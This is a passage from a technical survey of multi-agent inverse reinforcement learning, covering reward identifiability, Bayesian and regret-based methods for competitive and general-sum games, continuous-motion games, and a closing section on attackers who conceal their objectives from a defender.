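With finite data, the analyst doesn't know the policies exactly either, which can make the feasible set impossible to estimate under exact Nash play. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Player 2 always chooses the same action, and player 1 chooses B almost every time. If player 1 never chooses A, then A's payoff can be anything up to B's. If player 1 chooses A even once in a billion rounds, the two payoffs must be equal. A tiny change in behaviour can shrink the feasible set abruptly, and no fixed number of observations can rule out such a change.

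The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has at least a known probability $\pi_{\min}$. If $\pi_{\min}=0.001$, the analyst needs about 3,000 rounds for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an action that rare. Barbara and colleagues prove that the number of observations must also grow in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$ to estimate the set of consistent payoffs within $\epsilon$. Alternatively, the analyst can accept payoffs under which the observed play is only an approximate equilibrium. This larger set still contains the true payoffs, but estimating it requires more data as the tolerance shrinks.

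Logit players use every action, so this jump does not arise, but rare actions remain a problem. For a reward $r$ and its counterpart $\hat r$ computed from estimated policies, Freihaut and Ramponi bound the error $|r(s,a,b)-\hat r(s,a,b)|$ by

$$\frac{1}{\nu(b\mid s)\,\hat\nu(b\mid s)}\Big(\tfrac1\lambda\big|\log\mu(a\mid s)-\log\hat\mu(a\mid s)\big|+\gamma E+r_{\max}\mathrm{TV}(\nu,\hat\nu)\Big),$$

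where $E$ is the largest error in the predicted value of the next state. If the opponent chooses $b$ 5 per cent of the time, the factor in front is about 400. Their bound on the number of samples contains $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any action, so halving this probability multiplies the bound by 16. The more careful the players are, the rarer their mistakes, and the mistakes are what reveal the payoff differences. The analysis also assumes that the analyst can sample every state and joint action at will, which avoids the problem of unvisited states.

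### Predicting play without choosing a reward

An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour can avoid choosing among the feasible rewards. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell developed such a method for one-shot games in *Computational Rationalization*. They assume that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use, with unknown weights $w$. For a deviation $\phi$ from a distribution of joint actions $\sigma$, let $\Delta_\phi(\sigma)$ be the average change in the deviating player's features. The player's gain is then $w^\top\Delta_\phi(\sigma)$. The predicted play $\hat\sigma$ must satisfy

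$$\max_\phi\,w^\top\Delta_\phi(\hat\sigma)\ \le\ \max_\phi\,w^\top\Delta_\phi(\sigma^E)\qquad\text{for every } w.$$

They prove that this holds exactly when each vector $\Delta_\phi(\hat\sigma)$ is a weighted average of the vectors $\Delta_{\phi'}(\sigma^E)$ from the observed play. If one were not such an average, a plane would separate it from all the observed vectors. Some weights $w$ perpendicular to that plane would then make the deviation $\phi$ more profitable than any deviation from the observed play. The conditions themselves do not contain $w$.

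Many predictions usually satisfy these conditions, and the method picks the one with the most entropy. This choice minimises the worst-case logarithmic loss over all behaviour that the conditions allow. The number of observations needed for the regret guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of deviations and features. It does not depend directly on the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

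One test of the method simulated seven drivers who each chose one of four routes home, giving 16,384 possible outcomes. The drivers played an approximate correlated equilibrium and cared mainly about time and a little about fuel. After 16 observations, the method predicted their choices nearly as well as it ever would. An estimate based on outcome frequencies needed about 10,000 observations to predict them better than the method did.

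They then changed the game and asked for predictions without new data. They assumed that, for any weights, low regret in the old game implies low regret in the new one, but allowed some violation of this. The table compares their prediction error with that of a logistic model. Choosing routes uniformly at random would score about 6.8, and the true distribution about 2.7.

| Change | Logistic model | Regret-based method |
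|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Additional driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The regret-based method came close to the true distribution in most of these games, while a table of recorded frequencies could not be applied to a new route. But the drivers were near an equilibrium by design, and the method used the same features that determined their payoffs. Real drivers may care about things the analyst has not thought to measure.

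### Rewards that miss the structure of the game

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a reward can explain play well yet misrepresent the game. Their method, IESAR, simplifies the problem by treating the other players as part of the environment and running single-agent inverse reinforcement learning for each player. They prove that the recorded policies form an approximate equilibrium under the learned rewards. In one-shot games, if the experts' policies are an approximate equilibrium under the true rewards, so are policies trained on the learned rewards. Both results require single-agent methods whose policies earn nearly as much as the expert under every candidate reward. This requirement rules out trivial rewards such as zero.

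They applied it to Chicken, where two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither does, both lose 10. The demonstrations showed the first driver swerving and the second going straight. Whatever the other driver did, the learned reward gave the first driver 0.255 for swerving and $-0.245$ for going straight, and gave the second $-0.233$ for swerving and 0.267 for going straight. These rewards reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, but contain no penalty for a crash. A policy trained on the second driver's reward would therefore go straight even against a new opponent who also went straight.

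Fu and colleagues call a learned reward $\hat r$ player-agnostic if the best response earns almost the same under it as under the true reward $r$, against every possible opponent:

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i}V_{i,\hat r}^{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}-\max_{\pi_i}V_{i,r}^{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}\Big|<\epsilon\qquad\text{for every } i \text{ and } \pi_{-i}.$$

The emphasis on every opponent is right, but comparing best-response values is not a reliable test. Adding 10 to all payoffs changes the value by 10 without changing behaviour. Worse, a learned reward can match the true best-response values exactly and still make the wrong action optimal. If we exchange the two rows of player 1's payoffs in the A-or-B game, A gives 0 or 1 and B gives 2 or 0. The best-response value is still the larger of $2q$ and $1-q$ against every opponent, but the best response is now B wherever it used to be A. It would be better to measure how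 much true reward a player loses by optimising the learned reward against each opponent.

To meet their criterion, Fu and colleagues suggest recording the same player against different opponents, or restricting the possible rewards until the behaviour identifies them. They test the restriction on auctions, where the rules are known and the analyst may only need to find how much the item is worth to each bidder. Suppose a bidder with valuation $v$ bids $b$ against one rival whose bids are uniform between 0 and 1, and the winner pays their own bid. The bidder's expected payoff is $(v-b)b$, which is largest at $b=v/2$, so a bid of 0.30 reveals a valuation of 0.60.

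They simulated auctions with four bidders, using smoothed rules under which a higher bid makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The estimated mean valuations were close to the true ones in first-price, second-price and generalised second-price auctions (search engines use the generalised second-price auction to sell advertising slots). They then lowered the mean valuations of three of the bidders by 1 in a first-price auction. The table shows the fourth bidder's average payoff, and its equilibrium row shows what a bidder with the true reward would earn.

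| Method | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Cloning | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Neural network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Learned valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The learned valuation lost almost nothing against the new rivals, while the neural network reward did no better than a clone that never changed its bidding. The difference between the neural network reward and the clone is not meaningful, because the clone's results had a standard deviation of 0.117 between training runs. The result suggests that inferring a reward is worth the effort only when the analyst knows enough about its form. It is weaker evidence about cases where the assumed form is wrong, since the valuation model here was correct.

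Fu and colleagues also estimated exploitability in keep-away by training one side further against the other's fixed policy. The largest gain was 0.032 for cloning, 0.033 for MAGAIL and 0.067 for IESAR, compared with 41.3 for random play. This suggests imitation can be robust when games start from random positions, as these did. However, IESAR's agent earned $-6.50$ against the expert agent's $-3.84$. In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium expert, such a large loss would imply a much larger incentive to deviate. Keep-away is only nearly zero-sum, but the mismatch suggests the further training may have missed profitable deviations.

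### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity in the reward does little harm when the goal is to predict more games between the same players under the same rules. For example, the A-or-B payoffs with $k=1$ and $k=-1$ predict the same frequencies. The main problems are rewards that fit any behaviour, such as zero, and rewards that have additional equilibria, since a program that solves the game may find the wrong one. Cloning avoids both problems for such predictions.

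Changed dynamics are riskier, because shaping terms may no longer cancel. Suppose every outcome of a game has a true reward of zero, but the inferred reward gives $\gamma$ for an action that leads to room X and subtracts 1 on leaving X. These cancel after discounting. If the action now leads to room Y instead, the player receives $\gamma$ without the later penalty, so the inferred reward favours an action that has no true value. The shaping would be harmless if the analyst attached the $\gamma$ to entering X rather than to the action.

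A new opponent, or a new policy for an old one, can make the ambiguity expensive even in a one-shot game. Suppose player 1 in the A-or-B game knows its own payoffs but not player 2's, and has recorded player 2's logit responses only while choosing A with probability 0.522. Let $x$ be how much more player 2 loses by choosing A rather than B when player 1 chooses A, and $y$ the same difference when player 1 chooses B. With $\lambda=1$, the recordings give

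$$0.522x+0.478y=0.565.$$

The true values are $x=2$ and $y=-1$, but $x=-0.87$ and $y=2.13$ fit the recordings equally well. If player 1 relied on the wrong pair, it would choose A every time, expecting player 2 to choose A 70 per cent of the time and expecting an average payoff of 1.41. Player 2 would actually choose A only 12 per cent of the time, and player 1 would receive an average of 0.24. Choosing A about 45 per cent of the time would have given player 1 an average of 0.69. More recordings in which player 1 chooses A with frequency 0.522 would not determine the values, but recordings at any other frequency would give a second equation and determine both $x$ and $y$.

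In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove that this problem can be unavoidable. They study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who gives a logit response. In some games, whichever single policy the leader uses to collect data, no method can keep the leader's later loss below a fixed amount with probability above one half, even with unlimited data.

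Their algorithm therefore varies the leader's policy. After each response, it updates the estimated reward and chooses the policy that should produce the most informative next response. The expected loss falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/K}$ after $K$ responses, where $d$ is the number of reward features, and no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies only to one-shot games with a known rationality parameter, and it requires a preliminary phase whose length can grow exponentially with that parameter and the size of the reward weights. In a simulated conflict between rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed every alternative, including methods that learned from equilibrium play supplied by an oracle. The simulated poachers followed the assumed logit model, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work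 with real poachers.

Varying the opponent still does not reveal all of what a player wants. In the sponsor example, player 1 earns five extra units whenever player 2 chooses A, but this bonus does not change how player 1 acts against any opponent. To detect the bonus, the analyst would need to see player 1 make a choice that affects what player 2 does, such as whether to pay to face an opponent who favours A.

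## Algorithms that infer rewards in competitive games

Many reward functions fit the same recorded games, but an algorithm has to return one. The choice is easier in two-player zero-sum games, where both players' moves are evidence about a single reward function.

A zero-sum game also has the same value at every equilibrium. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, use this fact to compare experts with equilibrium players, so their algorithm can use whichever equilibrium it finds.

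### A Bayesian method for minimax players

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and both players' complete policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and that these policies form an equilibrium. The method has three steps.

The analyst first specifies a Gaussian prior over player 1's rewards. Its mean $\mu$ is the analyst's best guess, and its covariance $\Sigma$ describes how uncertain each reward is and which rewards tend to vary together.

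The second step turns the equilibrium assumption into constraints. Let $r$ list the reward for every state and joint action. With the policies fixed, player 1's values $V$ and action values $Q$ are linear in $r$:

$$V=(I-\gamma G)^{-1}Br,\qquad Q=r+\gamma PV.$$

Here $B$ averages the rewards over the players' actions, $G$ contains the transition probabilities under their policies, and $P$ contains those for each joint action. The policies are an equilibrium exactly when neither player can gain by changing an action in any state:

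$$\sum_b\pi_2(b\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b)\le V(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \sum_a\pi_1(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b)\ge V(s)\ \text{ for every } b.$$

Finally, the method picks the most probable reward function that meets these constraints, by solving

$$\min_r\ \tfrac12(r-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)$$

subject to them. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. The result is the feasible reward function closest to the analyst's guess, with distance measured by $\Sigma$.

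Suppose an analyst of the A-or-B game guesses that any match pays player 1 one unit and a mismatch pays nothing, and is equally and independently unsure about all four payoffs. From exact Nash play, the method returns

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.18&0.09\\0.09&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

Matching on A now matters twice as much as matching on B, as in the real game. But the payoff differences are only about half their true size, because the guess sets their scale. The guess also sets the sign, so an analyst who guessed that player 1 loses one unit from a match would get the same matrix with every sign reversed.

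Lin and colleagues assume that every reward function of interest has only one equilibrium, but their constraints do not enforce this. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the constraints, so if that is the analyst's guess, the method returns it regardless of what the players did.

### What the prior contributed in the soccer game

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simplified game of soccer on a 4-by-5 grid. Each player can move, stand still or, if they have the ball, shoot. A shot's probability of success depends only on the shooter's square and ranges from 1 at the goal to 0 in the far corners. If the players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. The game has 800 states, and the analyst received exact equilibrium policies for all of them.

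They combined three guesses about the rewards with two covariance matrices. In the simpler matrix, all rewards are independent. The other encodes the facts that a shot's value depends only on the shooter's position and that all actions other than shooting have the same reward in a given state. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the inferred shooting probabilities.

| Analyst's guess | Independent rewards | Structured rewards |
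|---|---|---|
| Possession is worth 0.8 everywhere | 0.454 | 0.067 |
| Goal somewhere on the end line, every shot worth 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.039 |
| Goal squares known, every shot worth 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.026 |

Rating every shot at 0.8 without watching any play gives an error of 0.49, and rating every shot at 0.5 gives 0.31. When the prior had a mean of 0.8 and treated rewards as independent, complete knowledge of both policies reduced the error only from 0.49 to 0.45. With a structured prior the error fell to 0.07, because evidence about a shot with the opponent in one place also applied to the same shot with the opponent elsewhere. Lin and colleagues conclude that the prior's covariance matters more than its mean. That is true here, but the structure they supplied was exactly right, and an analyst of a real game would have to guess it.

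They then lowered the chance of losing the ball to 0.4. A player computed an equilibrium policy from the learned rewards and played 10,000 rounds against an opponent who knew the true rewards. With structured rewards, the learner won 49 to 50 per cent of the decided games, whichever guess it started from. With independent rewards, it won 38 per cent from either of the better guesses and none from the first, while a player who moved at random won 23 per cent. The learner probably won none from the first guess because that guess rewards possession, which gives a player little reason to risk the ball by trying to score.

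Even with structured rewards, the values of some shots were poorly determined when players rarely lost the ball. If the ball changes hands with probability 0.2, a player can dribble to the goal at least 41 per cent of the time, and so never shoots from squares where a shot succeeds 10 or 30 per cent of the time. Recordings of such play give only an upper limit on the value of those shots.

### Comparison with single-agent inference

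An analyst who knows both policies could also treat player 2 as part of the environment and run a single-agent method on player 1. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) compared this approach with the multi-agent method on the same game, with structured rewards for both. One player computed its policy from the single-agent rewards and the other from the multi-agent rewards, and they played 5,000 rounds in each setting. The table shows the percentage of decided games that the multi-agent side won, for three probabilities of losing the ball in a collision.

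| Analyst's guess | Probability 0 | Probability 0.6 | Probability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Goal on the end line | 77 | 63 | 62 |
| Goal squares known | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The single-agent method recovers only the average of each reward over player 2's actions. It also discards the constraints from player 2's choices, which are half the evidence in a zero-sum game. These disadvantages explain why it lost, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues do not explain why the single-agent side did best with the moderately accurate guess but, with the most accurate one, lost every game that wasn't a draw.

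### Experts who are not at equilibrium

The Bayesian method treats every recorded action as equilibrium play. Suppose player 2 in the crossing game crosses by mistake in one of every ten games, and player 1 always replies with L. If this were equilibrium play, crossing and staying would have to give player 2 the same payoff, so L would have to be worth 0. The method therefore rules out the true payoff of 1.

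Wang and Klabjan replace the constraints with a measure of how much worse the experts do than equilibrium players. For a candidate reward $R$, let $\mu_R$ and $\nu_R$ be equilibrium policies, and let $V_R^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ be player 1's expected return from state $s$. Then

$$V_R^{\mu_R,\nu^E}(s)\ \ge\ V_R^{\mu_R,\nu_R}(s)\ \ge\ V_R^{\mu^E,\nu_R}(s).$$

An equilibrium player 1 earns at least the value of the game against the expert, and the expert player 1 earns at most the value against an equilibrium opponent. The algorithm looks for a reward that brings the outer terms close together, on average over the recorded states:

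$$\min_R\ \mathbb E_s\Big[V_R^{\mu_R,\nu^E}(s)-V_R^{\mu^E,\nu_R}(s)\Big]+\phi(R).$$

The penalty $\phi$ excludes trivial rewards such as zero. In the crossing game with mistakes, the average gap is 0.09 under the true payoffs and 0.45 if L and R swap payoffs, so the objective correctly ranks the true payoffs above the swapped ones. The mistakes help because player 1's reply would otherwise never have appeared in the recordings. But a payoff of 0 for L reduces the gap to 0, so without the penalty the algorithm would still choose a reward that makes the mistakes harmless.

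The objective has another weakness in games that require randomising. In the A-or-B game, if either player uses their equilibrium strategy, player 1's expected payoff is $\tfrac23$ whatever the other player does. The gap under the true payoffs is therefore 0 whatever the experts do. It is also 0 under any other payoffs for which either player's equilibrium strategy fixes player 1's expected payoff in this way. The objective provides information about the payoffs only when some actions do worse than the equilibrium strategy against an equilibrium opponent.

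The algorithm alternates between solving the game for the current reward and updating the reward. To solve the game, it trains a neural network for each player against an opponent that it updates nine times as often, which keeps the opponent close to a best response. Wang and Klabjan prove that this worst-case objective has no local maximum other than the global one when policies are tables of probabilities. The proof does not cover neural networks, so the algorithm estimates how much each player could still gain by deviating and updates the reward only if the total is below a threshold.

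For each update, the method draws a recorded state and starts a simulated game there with one expert's recorded action. All other actions come from the current equilibrium policies. The method therefore needs samples of play and a simulator, but not a complete expert policy.

### Results on the chasing game

Wang and Klabjan tested the algorithm on a game in which two predators chase two prey on a 5-by-5 grid. The predators' reward is the negative of the distance between the more isolated prey and its nearest predator. The game has 390,625 states and 25 actions per side, so the Bayesian method's optimization problem would need about 20 million constraints. The demonstrators followed computed equilibrium policies, but each animal took a wrong action 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the time. At the highest rate, all four acted as intended in only 41 per cent of steps.

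They adapted the Bayesian method and Reddy and colleagues' decentralised method to neural networks, then compared the algorithm with both. The table gives results for the three error rates in order. A loss is how much worse the learned policies did against an equilibrium opponent than equilibrium policies did.

| Method | Correlation with true reward | Predators' loss (%) | Prey's loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
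| Wang and Klabjan | 0.65, 0.68, 0.66 | 12, 10, 13 | 4, 7, 9 |
| Bayesian, adapted | 0.28, −0.02, 0.12 | 24, 44, 69 | 34, 34, 33 |
| Decentralised, adapted | −0.31, −0.15, 0.11 | 197, 100, 200 | 39, 42, 41 |

The small losses at all three error rates are good evidence that the algorithm tolerates mistakes of this kind. The correlations are weaker evidence because the penalty $\phi$ already favored rewards that fall as the average distance between predators and prey rises. A rough calculation for randomly placed animals gives a correlation of about 0.6 between the average distance and the distance that determines the true reward. Much of the correlations of 0.65 to 0.68 could therefore come from the penalty.

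Wang and Klabjan checked for this by looking at policies from early in training, when the penalty still dominated. In those policies, the prey ran to opposite corners and the predators spread out along the diagonal between them. The final policies behaved differently, so the demonstrations did change behaviour. The check also weakens the comparison with the other two methods, because both used the same penalty and still ended with correlations near or below zero. Their adapted versions seem to have lost information they started with.

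The learned rewards also covered a narrower range when the demonstrators made more mistakes, as one would expect from an objective that favours rewards under which mistakes lower payoffs only slightly.

### Players with a known kind of noise

Liao and colleagues assume instead that the players follow a quantal response equilibrium with a known rationality parameter $\lambda$. The log-odds equations described earlier are then linear in the unknown weights $\theta$ that determine the payoffs.

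Their algorithm replaces the true probabilities in these equations with recorded frequencies, which gives an approximate system $\hat A\theta\approx\hat b$. If several solutions exist, no single estimate is justified, so the algorithm returns a confidence set of all the weights that nearly satisfy the equations:

$$\big\{\theta:\ \|\hat A\theta-\hat b\|^2\le\kappa_N\big\}.$$

The tolerance $\kappa_N$ shrinks as the number of recorded rounds $N$ grows, and the error of the set falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. In a Markov game, the same equations apply to the action values in each state. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from these action values gives the rewards.

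In the A-or-B game with $\lambda=1$, suppose the analyst knows that a mismatch gives zero reward and has to estimate only the two prizes, 2 and 1. The standard errors are about 0.40 and 0.31 after 1,000 rounds, and about 0.04 and 0.03 after 100,000 rounds.

Rewards are harder to infer when players are more careful. With $\lambda=10$, the errors after 1,000 rounds rise to about 0.94 and 0.48, because both players' probabilities are close to one third and the two equations are nearly the same. At the exact Nash equilibrium, the equations coincide and determine only that one prize is twice the other. The Bayesian method requires exact equilibrium play, so it is always limited to this least informative case and has to take the scale of the prizes from the prior.

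In practice, the analyst doesn't know $\lambda$. Virk and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights, then estimate $\lambda$ together with the payoffs. In the example, scaling the weights to length one would give 0.89 and 0.45, with $\lambda=2.24$. The ratio of the prizes is correct, but the value of $\lambda$ depends on the chosen length.

### General-sum games and the assumed solution concept

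Outside zero-sum games, the analyst also has to choose a solution concept. In their later work on general-sum games, Lin and colleagues derive a separate method for each of five concepts. Suppose the analyst sees both players in the Stag Hunt choose stag, and write $u(\text{stag},\text{hare})$ for a hunter's payoff from choosing stag when the partner chooses hare. The same observation then has different implications:

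| Assumed concept | What the analyst infers for each hunter |
|---|---|
| Adversarial equilibrium | Switching to hare alone gains nothing, and $u(\text{stag},\text{hare})\ge u(\text{stag},\text{stag})$ |
| Coordination equilibrium | $u(\text{stag},\text{stag})$ is the hunter's highest payoff in the game |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Switching alone gains nothing, and no other Nash equilibrium has a higher total payoff |
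| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The same, but compared with all correlated equilibria |
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | The two payoffs have the highest total, but either hunter might gain by switching |

In an adversarial equilibrium, a player never loses when the other player changes strategy. An analyst who assumes this equilibrium must conclude that a hunter earns at least as much pursuing a stag alone as with a partner, when in fact a lone hunter gets nothing. The cooperative assumption wrongly allows a hunter to gain by abandoning the partner, provided that the partner loses more.

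For the adversarial, coordination and cooperative cases, Lin and colleagues keep the Gaussian prior and the quadratic program and change only the constraints. In a zero-sum game, the adversarial constraints are the same as the minimax ones. The two utilitarian equilibria are harder because the analyst would have to compare the observed play with every other equilibrium. For these, the method uses a linear program that favours rewards under which the observed play earns a total close to what the best joint action in each state would give.

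Lin and colleagues state that utilitarian solutions always exist and are unique, but they are not unique when outcomes tie. If two hunters each earn 3 when both choose stag and 3 when both choose hare, the two outcomes are equally good under every utilitarian concept. Using the prior then also requires an assumption about how players choose between them.

Lin and colleagues tested four of the new methods on two small grid games in which players walk home, giving each method exact policies and the correct solution concept. The normalised errors ranged from 0 to 0.026, compared with 0.06 to 0.41 for a single-agent method and 0.08 to 0.11 for the decentralised method, which always assumes a Nash equilibrium. Lin and colleagues suggest that the errors were so low partly because moves had little randomness, the policies were exact, and the methods used strong prior knowledge. The results show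 the benefit of knowing the right solution concept, but the experiment did not include tests of the new methods with the wrong one.

A further test replaced the players' policies with random play in some of the 72 states of one grid game. The error of the utilitarian Nash method rose from 0 to 0.05 with one state missing and to 0.12 with ten, which exceeds the decentralised method's error of 0.10 with complete policies. Random play is a poor substitute because, under the method's constraints, it counts as deliberate, so all actions in those states must be equally good.

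In soccer, the adversarial method inferred rewards without assuming that the game was zero-sum. With the most informative prior, it won 25.3 per cent of games against an opponent with the true rewards and lost 24.8 per cent. Its results against the zero-sum method were almost identical, so dropping the assumption barely affected performance. With the least informative prior, it won none and lost 32 per cent.

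### Continuous motion

These methods list states and actions, which is impractical for people and vehicles that move continuously. Inverse dynamic games describe each player by a cost function with a few unknown weights, for example on effort, progress and closeness to others. They rely on small changes in movement causing small changes in cost.

Suppose two walkers who meet in a corridor need to step aside by one metre in total. Walker $i$ steps aside by $u_i$ and has the cost

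$$u_i^2+w_i(1-u_1-u_2)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is how much that walker minds a tight squeeze. At a Nash equilibrium neither can lower their cost by a small change, which requires $u_i=w_i(1-u_1-u_2)$. If the walkers step aside by 0.6 and 0.2 metres, they fall 0.2 metres short, so $w_1=3$ and $w_2=1$. The analyst can now predict that walker 1 would step aside by 0.75 metres for a robot that never gives way. A clone would still step aside by 0.6.

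Real encounters last many steps and involve noise. Mehr, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, define a noisy equilibrium for continuous games, in which players are more likely to choose lower-cost movements. They compute it exactly when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, and by repeated approximation otherwise. In simulated collision avoidance and on recorded traffic, their method learned a more accurate model of the costs than methods that ignore strategic interaction.

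Crowds are harder because everyone reacts to everyone else. Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, accept a small loss of accuracy to keep the computation manageable. On recordings of a busy campus crossing, their method improved on single-agent inference by more than a factor of two and ranked first among the methods compared, but it ranked third on sparser crowds. The scores measure how well the method predicts movement, so they don't show that the inferred weights match what the pedestrians care about.

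### Inference without solving the game

Wang and Klabjan's algorithm has to solve a game again whenever the reward changes. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, avoid this by checking whether the recorded play is an equilibrium, which is easier than finding one. For payoffs with parameters $\theta$, their problem has the form

$$\min_\theta\max_\pi\ \sum_i\Big(V_{i,\theta}^{\pi_i,\pi^E_{-i}}-V_{i,\theta}^{\pi^E}\Big).$$

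The inner maximization computes the players' total gain from deviating alone, and the outer minimization chooses payoffs that make this gain as small as possible. The problem can be solved in polynomial time under suitable conditions on the payoffs, including in general-sum games. A related version for market data predicted Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting method.

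Like the other equilibrium methods, this one can infer the wrong rewards when players are noisy. For the quantal response play with $\lambda=1$ in the A-or-B game, the players' total gain from deviating is 0.246 under the true payoffs and 0 if every payoff is zero. The choice of parameters must therefore exclude rewards that are trivial or too small.

### What each method must know

The methods trade one kind of knowledge for another:

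| Method | Dynamics | Record of play | Assumed rationality | Type of game | Knowledge about rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian minimax | Known | Policies in every state | Exact equilibrium | Zero-sum | Gaussian prior |
| Wang and Klabjan | Simulator | Samples | Close to equilibrium | Zero-sum | Penalty on implausible rewards |
| Liao and colleagues | Known or estimated | Samples | Logit with known $\lambda$ | Zero-sum | Features with few weights |
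| Virk and colleagues | Known or estimated | Samples | Logit with unknown $\lambda$ | Zero-sum | Features and a fixed scale |
| Five general-sum methods | Known | Policies in every state | Exact, with a named concept | General-sum | Prior or penalty |
| Mehr and colleagues | Model of motion | Trajectories | Noisy equilibrium | General-sum | Cost features |
| Goktas and colleagues | Simulator or formula | Policies or samples | Equilibrium | General-sum | Parametrised payoffs |

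Complete policies are the hardest requirement to meet, because recordings of skilled play rarely cover every state. Methods that work from samples do not formally require complete policies, but the rewards they infer for states that no player visits come from the features or the penalty, not from observed play.

The choice between the zero-sum methods depends on what the analyst knows about the players' mistakes. Mistakes that follow the logit form help determine the payoffs, including their sign, but if the mistakes take another form, the logit equations turn them into false payoff differences. Wang and Klabjan's objective does not assume the logit form, but it cannot use the frequencies of actions that are equally good against an equilibrium opponent.

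Every method in the table also needs prior knowledge about the rewards, so an analyst should compare each method's result with the result from that knowledge alone. In the soccer game, this comparison shows that the recordings contributed little until the analyst supplied the right structure. The adversarial method MA-AIRL has no explicit prior, but the form of its reward network has a similar effect.

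## Demonstrators who hide their objectives

All the methods so far assume that the players would have acted the same way if nobody had been learning from them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the learner only watches and that the demonstrator ignores the learner's need to learn.

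These assumptions are doubtful when the observer is an opponent. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, propose inferring an opponent's rewards in combat games, for example to lay a trap for one who is too aggressive. Their test data came from three predefined strategies, whereas a real opponent who expected the trap would have a reason to look cautious at first.

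### An attacker with two possible targets

Suppose an attacker strikes twice, each time at target X or target Y, and a defender can guard only one target at a time. An attack succeeds if its target is unguarded. One type of attacker gains 1 from each successful attack on X and nothing from attacks on Y, and the other type has the reverse payoffs. The two types are equally likely, and only the attacker knows its type. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and sees which target was attacked first before choosing which to guard next.

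In the first round the defender does not know which target the attacker values, so it guards each one half the time. In the second round the attacker has no further reason to hide its type, so it attacks the target it values. A sincere attacker also attacks that target in the first round and gains 0.5 on average. The defender then knows its type and guards that target, so the second attack gains nothing.

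A defender who assumes the attacker is sincere always guards the target of the first attack. The attacker can exploit this by striking the worthless target first. It gains nothing in that round, but the defender wrongly infers that the attacker wants that target. The defender then leaves the valued target open, and the attacker gains 1 in the second round.

At equilibrium, the attacker chooses its first target at random, so the defender learns nothing from it. The defender guards the target of the first attack three quarters of the time. A sincere attacker then gains $0.5+0.25$ and a deceptive one gains $0+0.75$, so both total $0.75$. The table gives the attacker's total gain.

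| First attack | Defender assumes sincerity | Defender at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Valued target | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Worthless target | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Whether the attacker should mix depends on the stakes. Let the second round be worth $k$ times as much as the first, and let $x$ be the probability that the first attack is sincere, with $x$ at least one half. After the first attack, a defender who knows $x$ believes with probability $x$ that the attacker values that target, and guards it. The attacker's total gain is

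$$\frac{x}{2}+k(1-x).$$

The first term is the gain from attacking sincerely now, and the second is the later value of the defender's remaining doubt. The attacker should always be sincere if $k$ is below one half, and should choose its first target with equal probability if $k$ is above one half.

More data may not help an analyst who assumes the demonstrator is sincere. Suppose the attacker keeps mixing evenly between X and Y for a hundred rounds while the defender guards each target half the time. An analyst who fits a logit model to the attacks will conclude, with more confidence each round, that the attacker values X and Y equally. A demonstrator who conceals its objective can thus lead the analyst to rule out the true reward, whereas the feasible reward set inferred from sincere demonstrators contains it, although that set is often too large.

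### Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2019) models this situation as a zero-sum Markov game in which only one player, the attacker, knows the reward function. Before play begins, the attacker's intent $\theta$ is drawn at random from a finite set, with probabilities that both players know. The attacker learns $\theta$, which then stays fixed. Both players see every state and every past action, but neither sees any rewards during the game.

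The defender's uncertainty takes the form of a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible intent. If the attacker follows policy $\pi^A$ and takes action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{\pi^A(a\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi^A(a\mid s,\theta')\,b(\theta')}.$$

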